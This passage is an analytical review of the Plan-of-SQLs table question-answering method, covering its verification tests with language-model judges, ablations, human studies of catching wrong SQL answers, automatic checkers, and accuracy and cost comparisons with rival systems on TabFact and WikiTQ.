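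A score below this baseline doesn't mean that a judge is useless. Let $a$ be the system's accuracy, $s$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts and $c$ the share of wrong answers that the judge catches. The verification score is

$$V = a\,s + (1-a)\,c$$

Accepting everything gives $s=1$ and $c=0$, so $V=a$. With GPT-3.5, POS gives about 3.6 right answers on TabFact for every wrong one, so a judge who rejects even a modest share of the right ones loses more than they can gain by catching errors. GPT-4o-mini's 76.74% could come from catching 60% of the wrong answers and accepting 81% of the right ones. It could also come from catching no wrong answers and rejecting 2% of the right ones. Many users would want the first kind of judge, because trusting a wrong answer is worse for them than rechecking a right one. Nguyen and colleagues report only the overall score, so readers can't tell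 which case applies.

POS looks better when compared with a judge that ignores the explanation, decides for itself whether the statement is true, and accepts the system's answer if it matches. On true-or-false statements, such a judge is right about the system's answers exactly as often as it is right about the statements. GPT-4o-mini gets 71.17% of TabFact statements right when it answers directly, and it judged 76.74% of the system's answers correctly with POS explanations, which suggests that the explanations helped. With the other three kinds of explanation it scored between 55% and 61%, so they seem to have misled it. To confirm this, the team would have to run the same judges on the same answers without explanations.

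DATER and Chain-of-Table probably scored low because their explanations gave judges reason to reject correct answers. If the answers judged were GPT-3.5's, GPT-4o-mini must have rejected at least 29% of DATER's correct ones, since rejecting fewer would have given it a higher score even if it had caught no errors. In the football example, both systems gave the correct verdict from a table with one game too many. A judge who counts the rows has good reason to reject that verdict, but is marked wrong for doing so. Careful reading works better with POS because its answer depends on the table shown.

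On WikiTQ, the team compared only DATER and POS:

| Judge | DATER | POS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.50 | 72.38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.58 | 71.93 |
| GPT-4o | 73.31 | 74.45 |
| Accepts all, GPT-3.5 answers | 52.81 | 54.80 |
| Accepts all, GPT-4o-mini answers | 58.83 | 59.32 |

On WikiTQ, the judges did better than they would have by accepting every answer. For POS, the margin was 17 to 20 points when the answers came from GPT-3.5 and 13 to 15 when they came from GPT-4o-mini, so the judges must have caught many wrong answers. Relative to that baseline, WikiTQ gives much stronger evidence that the judges could tell right from wrong, though Nguyen and colleagues consider it the harder benchmark for verification. The evidence is stronger partly because POS makes more mistakes on WikiTQ, so judges can gain more by catching them.

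The evidence that POS is better than DATER in this respect is weaker. POS led by 7.4 points with GPT-4o-mini and by 1.1 with GPT-4o, and trailed by 1.1 with GPT-4. The judges may also have caught errors by working out the answers themselves. A run without explanations would have shown whether they did.

### Which parts of the explanation mattered

To find out what makes POS explanations useful, Nguyen and colleagues removed one component at a time and repeated the verification test with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one version, the planner could combine several conditions in a step. In another, the model wrote a series of SQL commands directly, without an English plan. In the third, a language model changed the tables itself instead of writing SQL.

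| Version | TabFact | WikiTQ |
|---|---|---|
| Full POS | 76.74 | 71.93 |
| Without atomic steps | 76.65 (-0.09) | 71.74 (-0.19) |
| Without the English plan | 67.96 (-8.78) | 66.20 (-5.73) |
| Without SQL execution | 64.19 (-12.55) | 66.54 (-5.39) |

Atomic steps had no measurable effect on the checker in this test, although the paper concludes that all three components contribute meaningfully. A drop of 0.09 points is about two statements out of 2,024, and 0.19 points is about eight questions out of 4,344. Both are far smaller than the chance variation between two runs of this size. Atomic steps may still make the system more accurate.

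Atomic steps might help people even where they don't help a language model. One of the paper's examples uses a table from a 1970 motorcycle race on the Isle of Man. The atomic plan first selects the rider Brian Finch, which leaves one row, and then selects rows where the team is Suzuki, which leaves none. The row left after the first step shows that Finch rode for Velocette, so the reader can see why the plan returns FALSE. The version without atomic steps tests the rider, the team and a rank above 3 at once. It also ends with an empty table, but the reader has to search the original rows to find out which condition failed. A tired person might not bother to do that search, though a model can do it easily.

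Removing SQL execution did the most damage on TabFact, while removing the English plan did slightly more on WikiTQ. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the importance of SQL to the highlighting maps, since a judge can become suspicious when a highlighted cell has nothing to do with the question. The experiment doesn't isolate that effect, because the highlighting is worked out from the SQL commands. Removing SQL therefore took away both the exact execution and the exact highlighting. Showing judges the same steps and tables without the highlighting would test its effect directly.

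Removing a component also changes the answers that the judge checks. Without SQL execution, the accuracy of POS with GPT-4o-mini on WikiTQ fell to 27.05%. Someone who rejected all of those answers would score about 73%, well above the judge's 66.54%. The falls in the table therefore reflect changes in both the clarity of the explanations and the accuracy of the system.

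## Whether people and automatic checkers catch wrong SQL answers

In the POS study, people predicted what the system had answered, and only language models judged whether its answers were right. Evidence on whether steps help people catch mistakes has to come from studies of other systems, most of which answer questions about databases with several tables.

### Finding faults with and without steps

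Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, ran a study close to a test with planted errors. They recruited 18 people who regularly analysed data in Python and gave each of them six questions, such as which five Nivea products had the highest ratings. They chose the questions and altered the data so that the AI tool reliably made two mistakes on each. On the Nivea question, it missed Nivea's sub-brands and did not clean the rating column.

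Participants knew that finding mistakes was their job. When they thought the result was right, they told the experimenter, who gave a hint if a fault remained. Each person answered two questions with each of three versions of the tool:

- The conversational version solved the whole task at once, and the user could ask for changes in a chat.
- The phasewise version showed its assumptions, then a plan, then the code, and the user could edit each.
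- The stepwise version showed the assumptions and code for one step at a time, also editable.

In 31 of the 108 attempts, participants said they had finished when an error remained. They needed 13 hints with the conversational version, 10 with the phasewise one and 8 with the stepwise one. Although they needed the fewest hints with the stepwise version, differences this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.606), and a study of 18 people could miss a real benefit. Participants still said that both structured versions made checking easier. One participant felt less need to validate the result after inspecting every step, which is reasonable only if the inspections catch the errors.

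Ning, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, tested repair instead. They gave 26 people SQL queries that language models had got wrong on Spider, a benchmark of questions about databases. Nine of the participants were SQL novices, and seven were experienced users. In 45 minutes, each person worked through about 22 queries, with a randomly chosen type of help for each:

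| Help | Queries repaired correctly |
|---|---|
| None, just editing the SQL | 55% |
| Step-by-step explanation (DIY) | 56% |
| Diagram of the query (SQLVis) | 60% |
| Conversation with the system (MISP) | 53% |

These differences could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.82). Half the participants still ranked DIY the most useful, and most thought it helped them find errors.

They may have been right, because the study scored repairs, which DIY handled poorly. DIY's drop-down menus let people replace a wrong column name but not add a clause, so someone who noticed a missing condition still had to write the SQL by hand. The study also doesn't measure how often people reject correct queries, because every query in it was wrong.

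### Letting people edit the steps

*Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes STEPS, a system that makes repairs easier. A model writes a whole SQL query. Fixed rules then turn each clause into an English sentence, and the user can rewrite, add or delete sentences. The system regenerates SQL only for the sentences that the user changed. Unlike POS, STEPS derives the English from the SQL, which leaves much less room for the two to differ.

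SQLucid, from Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SQLucid*, builds on STEPS. It shows the intermediate result of each step and highlights the table or column that a phrase refers to. The teams tested the two systems in nearly the same way. Participants, most of whom knew little or no SQL, had ten minutes with each of three tools to complete eight Spider tasks. The scores are the percentages of finished tasks that were correct:

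| Study | MISP | DIY | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEPS, 24 people | 57 | 68 | 86 |
| SQLucid, 30 people | 56 | 67 | 85 |

People could skip a task, so finishing one meant they thought the query was right. With both new systems, about one in seven finished tasks was wrong. SQLucid's users still rated their confidence in its queries at 6.42 out of 7 on average.

Tian and colleagues compare the 85% with the 48% of tasks on which SQLucid's first query was correct. But the 85% leaves out tasks that people skipped or didn't reach. On average, people got about 5.6 of all eight tasks right, or 70%.

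The same figures give a rough estimate of how many errors people missed. Users finished 6.6 tasks on average and got about 1.0 of them wrong. If 52% of the finished tasks (3.4) began with a wrong query, and users never made a correct query wrong, then about three in ten of the wrong queries were still wrong when users accepted them.

The advantage over DIY can't come from steps alone, because DIY has steps too. Free editing is a more likely reason. Another possible reason is that DIY ran its steps on a small sample of the data, which confused some users in earlier studies. Neither experiment included people who saw only the answer or only the SQL.

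A smaller study of SQLucid, with eight people, bears more directly on POS because it removed the intermediate results and the highlighting. With only the English steps, people finished an average of 4.9 tasks and got 81.6% of those right. With both features, they finished 6.4, got 84.3% right and were more confident. The features seem to have made people faster but hardly more accurate, though eight people are too few to be sure.

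People missed some simple mistakes. In the STEPS study, users who didn't look closely at the database sometimes failed to specify which column they meant when several tables had a column with the same name. One of SQLucid's developers tried 100 tasks and got 89% right. In one failure, the query looked for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database has "France". The developer accepted the query even though a filter like that would normally return no rows, which SQLucid can show.

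Tian and colleagues also tested STEPS with a simulated user who found every error and described every correction perfectly. Accuracy reached 97.9%, compared with 86% for people on the tasks they finished. The tasks and scoring differed, but the gap suggests the system could have fixed many of the remaining errors if people had noticed them and described them clearly.

### Wrong answers that look right

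People who know SQL miss errors as well. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, randomly assigned 20 analysts and graduate students to two groups. One group used a commercial system in which GPT-4o turned questions into SQL that users could read and edit, while the other wrote SQL by hand. Both groups answered the same 12 questions from BIRD, with hints naming the columns they needed.

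The group with GPT-4o was 31% faster per question but got 46% of answers right, compared with 64% for the group writing by hand. The difference in accuracy may be due to chance (p = 0.08), and part of it comes from one session in which the system kept timing out. Without that session, the scores are 50% and 64%.

Of the 65 wrong answers in the GPT-4o group, only five came from queries with an empty result, while 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. For example, one question asked how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people submitted a query with the pattern `'%Adam%'`, which also matches the surname Adams, and got 39 instead of 21.

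People's spoken remarks as they worked were a poor guide to whether they were right. In the four GPT-4o sessions with usable audio, participants said something positive during 23 tasks and got 10 of those wrong. However, the remarks could be about any stage of the work, not just the final answer.

Ipeirotis and Zheng say they can't tell from their data whether users notice when a query runs but returns a wrong answer. They didn't record the model's first queries, so we don't know how many errors people corrected or how many correct queries they made wrong.

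### Errors that steps expose and errors they hide

POS would probably have made the mistake about Adam easier to see. It would first select the matching authors and then count them, so the reader would see 39 names, including Douglas Adams. A single query that returns only the count doesn't show those names.

Whether steps expose a mistake depends on whether it leaves something visibly wrong in a step or its table:

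| Mistake | Example | What the reader can see |
|---|---|---|
| Value that isn't in the table | `'legal'` where the cells contain "Legal" | The table becomes empty |
| Wrong column | Sorting by Kentucky's points instead of its opponents' | The step names the wrong column |
| Numbers compared as text | A speed of "91.610" ranked above "257.320" | The top row doesn't have the highest speed |
| Pattern that is too loose | `'%Adam%'` | Some of the selected rows don't belong |
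| Missing condition | No test for "more than 20 points" | Every step looks correct |
| Misread question | "Four games" taken to mean exactly four | Every step looks correct |

A reader can find the first four by checking the steps against the table, although the third and fourth are hard to spot in a long table. To find the last two, the reader has to check the steps against the question, as with the football plan that left out a condition.

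Tian and colleagues suggest that a missing step is easy to recognise, but they didn't test this. In their example, a user asks for the average grade in each year, but no step groups the students by year. The user therefore gets one average instead of several, which changes the shape of the answer. A missing filter usually leaves the shape unchanged, so the example is weak evidence that people would notice an omission like the one in the football plan.

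There is little direct evidence on which errors people find. One of Ning's participants said an empty result had revealed a problem. Ning and colleagues report that people did better on errors confined to one part of a query, repairing 61% of wrong values and 48% of faulty joins between tables. But another breakdown in the same paper gives a 33% success rate on wrong values, so the pattern is unreliable.

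Shen, Wan and colleagues (2026) sorted 4,602 incorrect queries from four systems into 27 types of error in *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*. On BIRD, a checker could recognise 26.0% of the errors without knowing the question, because the query was invalid or made no sense for that database. Across both of their benchmarks, 30.9% were semantic errors, which a checker can identify only by comparing the query with the question. Most of the rest came from queries so badly wrong that the team couldn't say how to correct them.

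Better models seem to make fewer of the errors that are easy to spot. When one of the systems switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, its errors on BIRD fell from 786 to 448, and the share that a checker could recognise without the question fell from 24% to 17%. If this continues, a person checking a newer system will have fewer mistakes to find, but a larger share of them will require careful comparison with the question.

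### Automatic checkers

An automatic checker could make that comparison for every answer. Shukla, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built one called *TraceSQL*. It uses language models to list what a question requires and check whether the SQL meets each requirement. It combines the results with simple facts about the query, such as whether it contains `LIMIT`, to produce 67 features. A classifier made of seven decision trees then uses these features to accept or reject the query. A user can look up the evidence behind each feature.

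The team tested TraceSQL on 1,521 generated queries for 11 BIRD databases that it hadn't seen in training. They compared it with GradeSQL-7B, a language model trained to score SQL. The paper gives overall accuracy but not the overall detection and false-alarm rates, which can be worked out from its results for the individual databases:

| Checker | Wrong queries caught | Right queries rejected | Correct decisions |
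|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 57.3% |
| GradeSQL-7B | 53.8% | 39.8% | 57.5% |
| TraceSQL | 59.2% | 35.1% | 62.5% |

TraceSQL is better than GradeSQL-7B on every measure, but it still misses two wrong queries in five and rejects more than a third of the right ones. False alarms would be a greater problem with a more accurate system. If TraceSQL had the same rates with a system that was right 80% of the time, then out of 100 answers it would reject 12 of the 20 wrong ones and 28 of the 80 right ones. A user would have to recheck 40 answers to find 12 mistakes.

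TraceSQL also rejected about 40% of BIRD's own reference queries. Some of those rejections may be justified, because Shen and colleagues found errors in more than a tenth of the reference queries. But that error rate is too low to explain most of the rejections.

The features that most influenced TraceSQL included whether a query used `DISTINCT`, `LIMIT` or a calculation such as a count. These may help it recognise types of query that often go wrong, but a user can't learn from them what is wrong with a particular query. The user needs the evidence on whether the query meets each requirement, and the reliability of that evidence depends on the language models' judgments.

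Simpler checks catch fewer errors but also spoil fewer correct queries. Shen and colleagues tested several repair methods on queries that a system had written with GPT-3.5 on BIRD, 690 of which were wrong. One method had the model try again only when a query failed to run, returned nothing or had missing values in its result. It fixed 75 queries and spoiled 4 correct ones. Four other methods, which had the model recheck every query, fixed between 137 and 161 but spoiled between 47 and 55.

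Their own system, MapleDoctor, first looks for specific signs of error and calls a model only when fixed rules can't determine the repair. It repaired 15 more queries than the best existing method and broke 45 fewer.

POS could similarly warn the user when an intermediate table becomes empty. It shouldn't reject the answer automatically, because an empty table is sometimes correct.

### What an experiment with planted errors would have to measure

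Ipeirotis and Zheng propose planting wrong queries that run normally and measuring how often people catch them. For POS, the experiment would need to mix right and wrong answers without telling participants the proportion. It should report the share of wrong answers that people catch separately from the share of right answers they reject, because a single accuracy score would combine the two, as it did for the language-model judges of POS.

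The planted errors should include both kinds, such as misspelled values and missing conditions, with separate results for each. If seeing the steps helps people catch the first kind but makes them more willing to accept the second, the average could show no effect. Participants should also identify the faulty step or missing requirement before attempting a repair. Otherwise, someone could get credit for rejecting a wrong answer for a bad reason, or lose credit because the repair was difficult.

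Some correct answers probably come from wrong plans. A careful reader would accept the answer but reject the plan, so the experiment needs a separate judgment of each.

To show what the steps contribute, the researchers would have to randomly assign people to different explanations of the same answers. One group would see only the question, table and answer, another would also see a single SQL query, and a third would see the POS steps. Comparing versions with and without highlighting would show whether it helps people find errors or just makes them more confident. The researchers should also record confidence and time, and include long tables and people who can't read SQL.

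In such an experiment, each group would need to judge about 150 wrong answers to give the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 75%, even if every judgment were independent. If each session had ten answers, two of them wrong, each group would need about 75 sessions. Making half the answers wrong would reduce this to about 30 sessions, but it might make participants more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use.

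## How accurate Plan-of-SQLs is against other systems

Steps that people can check are a poor bargain if they make many more answers wrong. Nguyen and colleagues say that POS avoids this problem and that its accuracy is "on par (within 1–2 points)" with existing methods. Their main comparison uses GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and a dash means that they give no score:

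| Method | TabFact, GPT-3.5 | WikiTQ, GPT-3.5 | TabFact, GPT-4o-mini | WikiTQ, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 70.45 | 51.84 | – | – |
| Model with worked examples | 71.54 | 52.56 | – | – |
| Model reasons step by step | 65.37 | 53.48 | – | – |
| Text-to-SQL | 64.71 | 52.90 | – | – |
| DATER | 78.01 | 52.81 | 80.98 | 58.83 |
| Binder | 79.17 | 56.74 | 84.63 | 58.86 |
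| Chain-of-Table | 80.20 | 59.90 | 84.24 | 55.60 |
| POS | 78.31 | 54.80 | 82.70 | 59.32 |

The claim holds on TabFact, where the best rival leads POS by 1.89 points with GPT-3.5 and 1.93 with GPT-4o-mini, fewer than 40 of the 2,024 statements in each case. It fails on WikiTQ with GPT-3.5, where Chain-of-Table leads by 5.10 points, or about 220 questions. POS has the highest WikiTQ score with GPT-4o-mini, but it leads Binder by only 20 of 4,344 questions, which could easily be chance.

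Splitting the question into steps helps much more on TabFact than on WikiTQ. With GPT-3.5, POS beats a single SQL query by 13.60 points on TabFact and by 1.90 on WikiTQ. Nguyen and colleagues mention only the TabFact figure when they say that POS surpasses other program-only systems "by wide margins".

### Rival scores that other teams did not reproduce

POS's lead on WikiTQ with GPT-4o-mini depends on surprisingly low scores for the other systems. Chain-of-Table's accuracy drops from 59.90 with the older model to 55.60 with GPT-4o-mini, while POS gains 4.5 points.

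Nguyen and colleagues probably took these scores from another paper. *TableMaster* (Cao and Liu, 2025) reports the same GPT-4o-mini scores for the three rivals, except for one digit in DATER's WikiTQ score, and says that it copied other methods' results from earlier work. A likely source is *PoTable* (2024), which tested rival systems on the same version of GPT-4o-mini.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Table Pruning in TableQA*, ran the rivals again. They used each system's complete pipeline and original settings, with GPT-4o-mini as the model:

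| System | TabFact, POS paper | TabFact, rerun | WikiTQ, POS paper | WikiTQ, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | 84.63 | 83.3 | 58.86 | 54.8 |
| DATER | 80.98 | 83.6 | 58.83 | 65.8 |
| Chain-of-Table | 84.24 | 88.9 | 55.60 | 67.5 |

If the rerun is right, POS trails Chain-of-Table by about 6 points on TabFact and 8 on WikiTQ. In PLANTA's experiments, Chain-of-Table scored even higher on WikiTQ, at 70.4. POS still compares well with Binder, the only one of the three in which a program gives the final answer. It is less than a point behind Binder on TabFact and 4.5 points ahead on WikiTQ. On these figures, POS is less accurate than the systems that let a model answer.

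Differences in answer format may explain part of the disagreement. *CRAFT* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested an open model, DeepSeek-R1-14B, with and without worked examples in the prompt. The examples raised its WikiTQ score from 54.3 to 70.0, but its TabFact score fell from 91.8 to 91.3. They may have helped mainly by teaching the model to write "2004" instead of a sentence containing 2004, since a few examples are unlikely to make a model much better at reading tables. Answer format matters on WikiTQ but hardly at all on TabFact, where the answer is true or false.

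The same uncertainty affects the simplest comparison, between POS and GPT-4o-mini answering directly. On WikiTQ, Nguyen and colleagues report 49.24% for the direct method; Guo, Ye and colleagues report 54.3%; and Cao and Liu report 59.53%. POS scores 59.32%, so its advantage ranges from about ten points to none, depending on whose prompt and scoring one accepts. On TabFact, POS scores higher than all three direct results, which range from 71.17% to 77.4%.

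### Removing one part at a time

Nguyen and colleagues also removed one part of POS at a time, as they had done when testing the explanations, and measured accuracy with GPT-4o-mini. The last row, from a separate test in the same paper, is for comparison:

| Version | TabFact | WikiTQ |
|---|---|---|
| Full POS | 82.70 | 59.32 |
| Without atomic steps | 78.11 | 50.02 |
| Without the English plan | 77.90 | 48.27 |
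| Without SQL execution | 79.84 | 27.05 |
| Model answers directly | 71.17 | 49.24 |

Every removal lowers accuracy, and removing SQL execution lowers it by 32 points on WikiTQ, to 27.05%. In that version, the language model has to follow the plan and write out a new table at every step, so a row that it drops or miscopies in step 1 is still missing or wrong in step 3. The same model gets 49.24% when it just reads the table and answers, so the lower score reflects how badly it carries out database operations, not how well it can answer without SQL. The loss on TabFact is under 3 points, probably because its tables are much shorter, with at most 804 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads).

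The other two results are hard to interpret because of the way POS plans. The full system's WikiTQ score almost certainly comes from planning one step at a time. The version without an English plan asks the model for the whole series of SQL commands, so it presumably has to plan everything in advance. When POS planned everything in advance but kept its English plan and atomic steps, it scored 77.22% on TabFact and 48.90% on WikiTQ, about the same as both reduced versions.

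Nguyen and colleagues don't specify whether the version without atomic steps also planned in advance. If it did, neither atomic steps nor the English plan made a measurable difference to accuracy, and the losses in the table would come from giving up one-step planning. To settle this, the team would have to remove each part while keeping the planning method fixed.

### The same model reasoning in words

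Measuring how much accuracy POS loses by making its steps checkable requires comparing it with the same model reasoning freely in words before answering. None of these versions reasons that way, and the main comparison has no such score for GPT-4o-mini. Cao and Liu tested the same version of the model on both benchmarks, simply telling it to reason step by step. It scored 87.40% on TabFact and 72.97% on WikiTQ, which is 4.7 and 13.7 points above POS.

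Here are those scores with others for GPT-4o-mini:

| System | What gives the final answer | TabFact | WikiTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| POS | SQL, with a model as fallback | 82.70 | 59.32 |
| Model writes one program | Program | 85.18 | 61.83 |
| PoTable | Program | 88.93 | 64.73 |
| Model reasons step by step | Model | 87.40 | 72.97 |
| H-STAR | Model | 89.4 | 74.9 |
| ProgramTab | Model | 89.6 | 76.0 |
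| TableMaster | Model or program | 90.12 | 78.13 |
| TabTrim | Model | 91.2 | 79.4 |

The H-STAR and ProgramTab scores come from *ProgramTab* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026). ProgramTab selects relevant columns, has a model write Python code to tidy the data, runs an SQL query and gives the result to a model, which answers the question from it. Guo, Ye and colleagues built TabTrim, which isn't purely a GPT-4o-mini system because they trained two smaller models to cut the table down before GPT-4o-mini reads it.

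Differences in scoring could explain some of the WikiTQ gap between POS and step-by-step reasoning, but they can't easily explain the TabFact gap of about 95 statements, because each statement has only two possible answers. Cao and Liu give two sizes for the WikiTQ test set, 4,217 and 4,344 questions. Some of their scores, such as 78.13%, are possible only with 4,344, the number Nguyen and colleagues used.

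POS also scores lower than other methods that get their answers from code. In the second row's method, the model writes a single program instead of a plan of small steps, and a computer runs it. This method scores about 2.5 points higher than POS on each benchmark. PoTable, which Cao and Liu describe as relying solely on symbolic reasoning (that is, on code), scores 6.2 points higher than POS on TabFact and 5.4 points higher on WikiTQ. So some of the accuracy that POS loses may be due to its particular design, and another system might recover it without having a model answer directly.

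With GPT-3.5, the order on TabFact is reversed. Cao and Liu's step-by-step prompt, run on a slightly later release of that model, scored 69.52%, nearly 9 points below POS. On WikiTQ it scored 59.92%, about 5 points above POS. Nguyen and colleagues expect POS to improve as models get better at planning. POS did gain 4 points on TabFact between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, but step-by-step reasoning gained 18.

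### Accuracy on large tables

Nguyen and colleagues say that POS copes better than its rivals with large tables. They sorted each test set by table length and divided it into three equal groups. For WikiTQ they print both a percentage and a count for each group, and the two don't match:

| WikiTQ group | Length in tokens | Printed accuracy | Printed count | Accuracy from the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
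| Small | 135–638 | 56.1% | 713 of 1,448 | 49.2% |
| Medium | 638–1,307 | 46.7% | 574 of 1,448 | 39.6% |
| Large | 1,307–33,675 | 47.8% | 558 of 1,448 | 38.5% |

The counts add up to 1,845 correct answers out of 4,344, or 42.5%. The printed percentages average 50.2%. Neither matches the overall score of 59.32%, which requires 2,577 correct answers, 732 more than the counts contain. Even if the counts leave out the fallback's answers, that can't explain the whole gap, because the fallback handles only about 590 questions.

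The percentages might instead leave out questions on which SQL failed. They would fit the counts if the groups for small, medium and large tables contained about 1,271, 1,229 and 1,167 questions. The team would then have dropped 12%, 15% and 19% of the questions in these groups, which would mean that SQL fails more often as tables grow. This is only a guess, and the total dropped, about 677, would again exceed the reported number of fallbacks.

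On either set of figures, accuracy is 8 to 11 points lower on large tables than on small ones, far more than chance would produce. Nguyen and colleagues call the relationship negligible because the correlation between a table's length and whether POS answers correctly is only -0.023. Correlation is a poor measure here because a few very long tables affect it disproportionately. Two thirds of the tables have at most 1,307 tokens, while the longest has 33,675. On TabFact, the counts and percentages agree and accuracy doesn't fall with size (79.1%, 85.2% and 81.5%), but even the longest TabFact table would be among the shorter two thirds of WikiTQ tables.

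Nguyen and colleagues compare POS with other systems on large tables, but the scores use two different definitions of "large". POS scored 47.8% on a group that starts at 1,307 tokens. The scores for Binder (6.41%), DATER (34.62%) and Chain-of-Table (44.87%) come from the Chain-of-Table paper, where a large table has over 4,000 tokens. In the same results, which Cao and Liu reprint, Chain-of-Table scored 52.25% on tables of 2,000 to 4,000 tokens and 68.13% on shorter ones, so it could well have beaten POS on a group that started at 1,307 tokens.

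The older scores may also reflect the limits of older models. Guo, Liu and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 could take in only about 4,000 tokens, so longer tables didn't fit. They list Binder at 0% on such tables with GPT-3.5 and at 29.6% with Codex, another OpenAI model.

POS puts the whole table in the planner's prompt and the current intermediate table in each translation prompt, so a table has to fit into a prompt before any SQL can shorten it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that POS would suit tables of millions of tokens, because SQL works the same way at any length. The database could handle tables that long, but they would still have to fit into the planner's prompt.

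ProgramTab avoids the problem by ranking the rows by relevance and showing the model only the top ten, while its code still runs on every row. It scored 68.0% with GPT-3.5 on WikiTQ tables of over 4,000 tokens. TableMaster scored 70.19% with GPT-4o-mini.

### How many model calls each system needs

POS needs far fewer language model calls than the systems in its main comparison. Nguyen and colleagues count 4 calls per WikiTQ question for POS, up to 25 for Chain-of-Table, 50 for Binder and 100 for DATER. They also count 2 database queries for POS and 5 to 50 for the others.

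Most of the difference comes from repeated sampling, in which a system generates the same output many times and takes a vote or keeps the best. DATER's 100 calls appear to be five tasks with 20 samples each. The effect of taking one sample per task can be estimated from the breakdown of the calls:

| System | Calls reported | Calls with one sample per task (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| DATER | 100 | 5 |
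| Binder | 50 | 1, plus any calls inside the program |
| Chain-of-Table | Up to 25 | Up to 11 |
| POS | 4 | 4 |

Repeated sampling therefore accounts for 95 of the 96 extra calls DATER makes and about 14 of the 21 Chain-of-Table makes. Without repeated sampling, Binder could need fewer calls than POS, depending on how often its program calls the model.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that POS doesn't need repeated sampling because its steps are so simple. That saves computation if the rivals need the extra samples to reach the accuracy in the main comparison. But Cao and Liu say the scores in their own table, which include nearly all the same figures for the rivals, come from single runs without voting. If so, Nguyen and colleagues took the rivals' accuracy from runs without voting but counted the computation they use with voting.

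POS's count of 4 calls isn't fixed either. Two are for planning and two are for translation, which fits a two-step plan written one step at a time. A three-step plan like the one for the football statement would take six calls, and a failed command would add another for the fallback.

Making fewer calls saves time. Guo, Liu and colleagues report that ProgramTab, with four calls, averaged 4 seconds per question, while DATER, with 100, took more than 10. ProgramTab can make more than four calls, since it tries failed code up to five times.

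POS made few model calls compared with systems from 2022 to 2024, but GPT-4o-mini answers more questions correctly by reasoning step by step in a single call. ProgramTab normally makes as many calls as POS and scores almost 17 points higher on WikiTQ.

### Results with newer models

Newer models do much better than GPT-4o-mini on both benchmarks. Pan and colleagues tested several systems on Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, and on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Their own system, CRAFT, turns the question into a statement and writes a second statement that contradicts it. A model then looks for evidence by reasoning from each one, and a final stage compares the two results:

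| Method | TabFact, Qwen3.5-27B | WikiTQ, Qwen3.5-27B | TabFact, GPT-5-mini | WikiTQ, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 88.0 | 70.0 | 94.7 | 85.2 |
| Binder | – | – | 94.5 | 84.2 |
| Chain-of-Table | 93.7 | 80.0 | 96.0 | 86.2 |
| Table-Critic | 93.9 | 85.4 | 95.5 | 86.7 |
| CRAFT | 95.3 | 86.1 | 96.2 | 87.8 |

In Table-Critic, language models criticise and revise one another's steps. CRAFT beats direct answering on WikiTQ by 16 points with Qwen3.5-27B, but by only 2.6 points with GPT-5-mini. On TabFact, any method has little room left to improve, since GPT-5-mini answering directly already scores higher than the 92.1% that human judges achieved on the original version of the test set.

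The Binder result is the most relevant to POS, because Binder is the only system in the table whose answers come from a program. With GPT-5-mini, Binder scores 1.0 point below direct answering on WikiTQ and 0.2 below on TabFact. This suggests that getting the answer from a program may reduce accuracy very little when the model is strong. But POS, unlike Binder, can't call a model from within its steps, so it might lose more accuracy.

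It's unclear how accurate POS would be with a model this strong. Nguyen and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-4o-mini, and the published comparisons for TableMaster, ProgramTab, TabTrim and CRAFT don't include POS.

Most of the top-scoring systems in these comparisons do not produce a checkable final answer. In H-STAR, ProgramTab, TabTrim and CRAFT, a language model writes the answer. *Evolving from Lessons* (Su, Pi and colleagues, 2026) describes another such system, SkillTGR, which turns the table into a network of linked rows and cells. A model then derives the answer from the retrieved part of the network.

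TableMaster is a partial exception. For each question, a model selects either reasoning in words or writing a program, and if it writes a program, the program's output is the answer. Cao and Liu tested TableMaster without the option of answering in words, so a program presumably produced every answer. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell by 1.73 points on TabFact, to 88.39%, and by 4.28 points on WikiTQ, to 73.85%. The WikiTQ score is still 14.5 points above that of POS, and slightly above that of the same model reasoning step by step.

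A system can therefore take its answers from executed code and be much more accurate than POS, but its steps are harder to check. In TableMaster, a model picks the relevant columns, reasons about the question in words, and then writes a program. The model could put a number it worked out in words straight into the code. A user would have to read the program to find out whether it computed the answer from the table, whereas a POS user can follow the plain-English steps and the highlighted cells.

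## When executable steps raise accuracy and when they lower it

POS differs from competing systems in its prompts and plans as well as its use of SQL, so comparing whole systems can't show how execution alone affects accuracy. A better test keeps the language model or the data the same and changes only how the system gets from the table to the answer.

### The same facts in columns and in sentences

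Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025), in *Same Content, Different Representations*, made two versions of each table that held the same facts in different forms. GPT-4o picked out columns that would make sense in a sentence, such as names and prices but not ID numbers, and grouped them into combinations. For each combination it wrote five sentence templates, which the team lightly corrected. Software filled the templates with each row's values, put the sentences in one new column and deleted the original columns. Two rows of the football table might become:

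| game | description |
|---|---|
| 4 | In a win over 9 georgia, Kentucky scored 26 points and allowed 0. |
| 5 | Kentucky allowed 0 points and scored 14 in a win over 10 vanderbilt. |

The condition `WHERE opponents = 0` no longer works because the column is gone. A query could search the sentences for "allowed 0", but it would have to cover every template, and the model that writes the SQL is given only the column names and a few sample values. A model that reads the whole table can still count the scoreless games.

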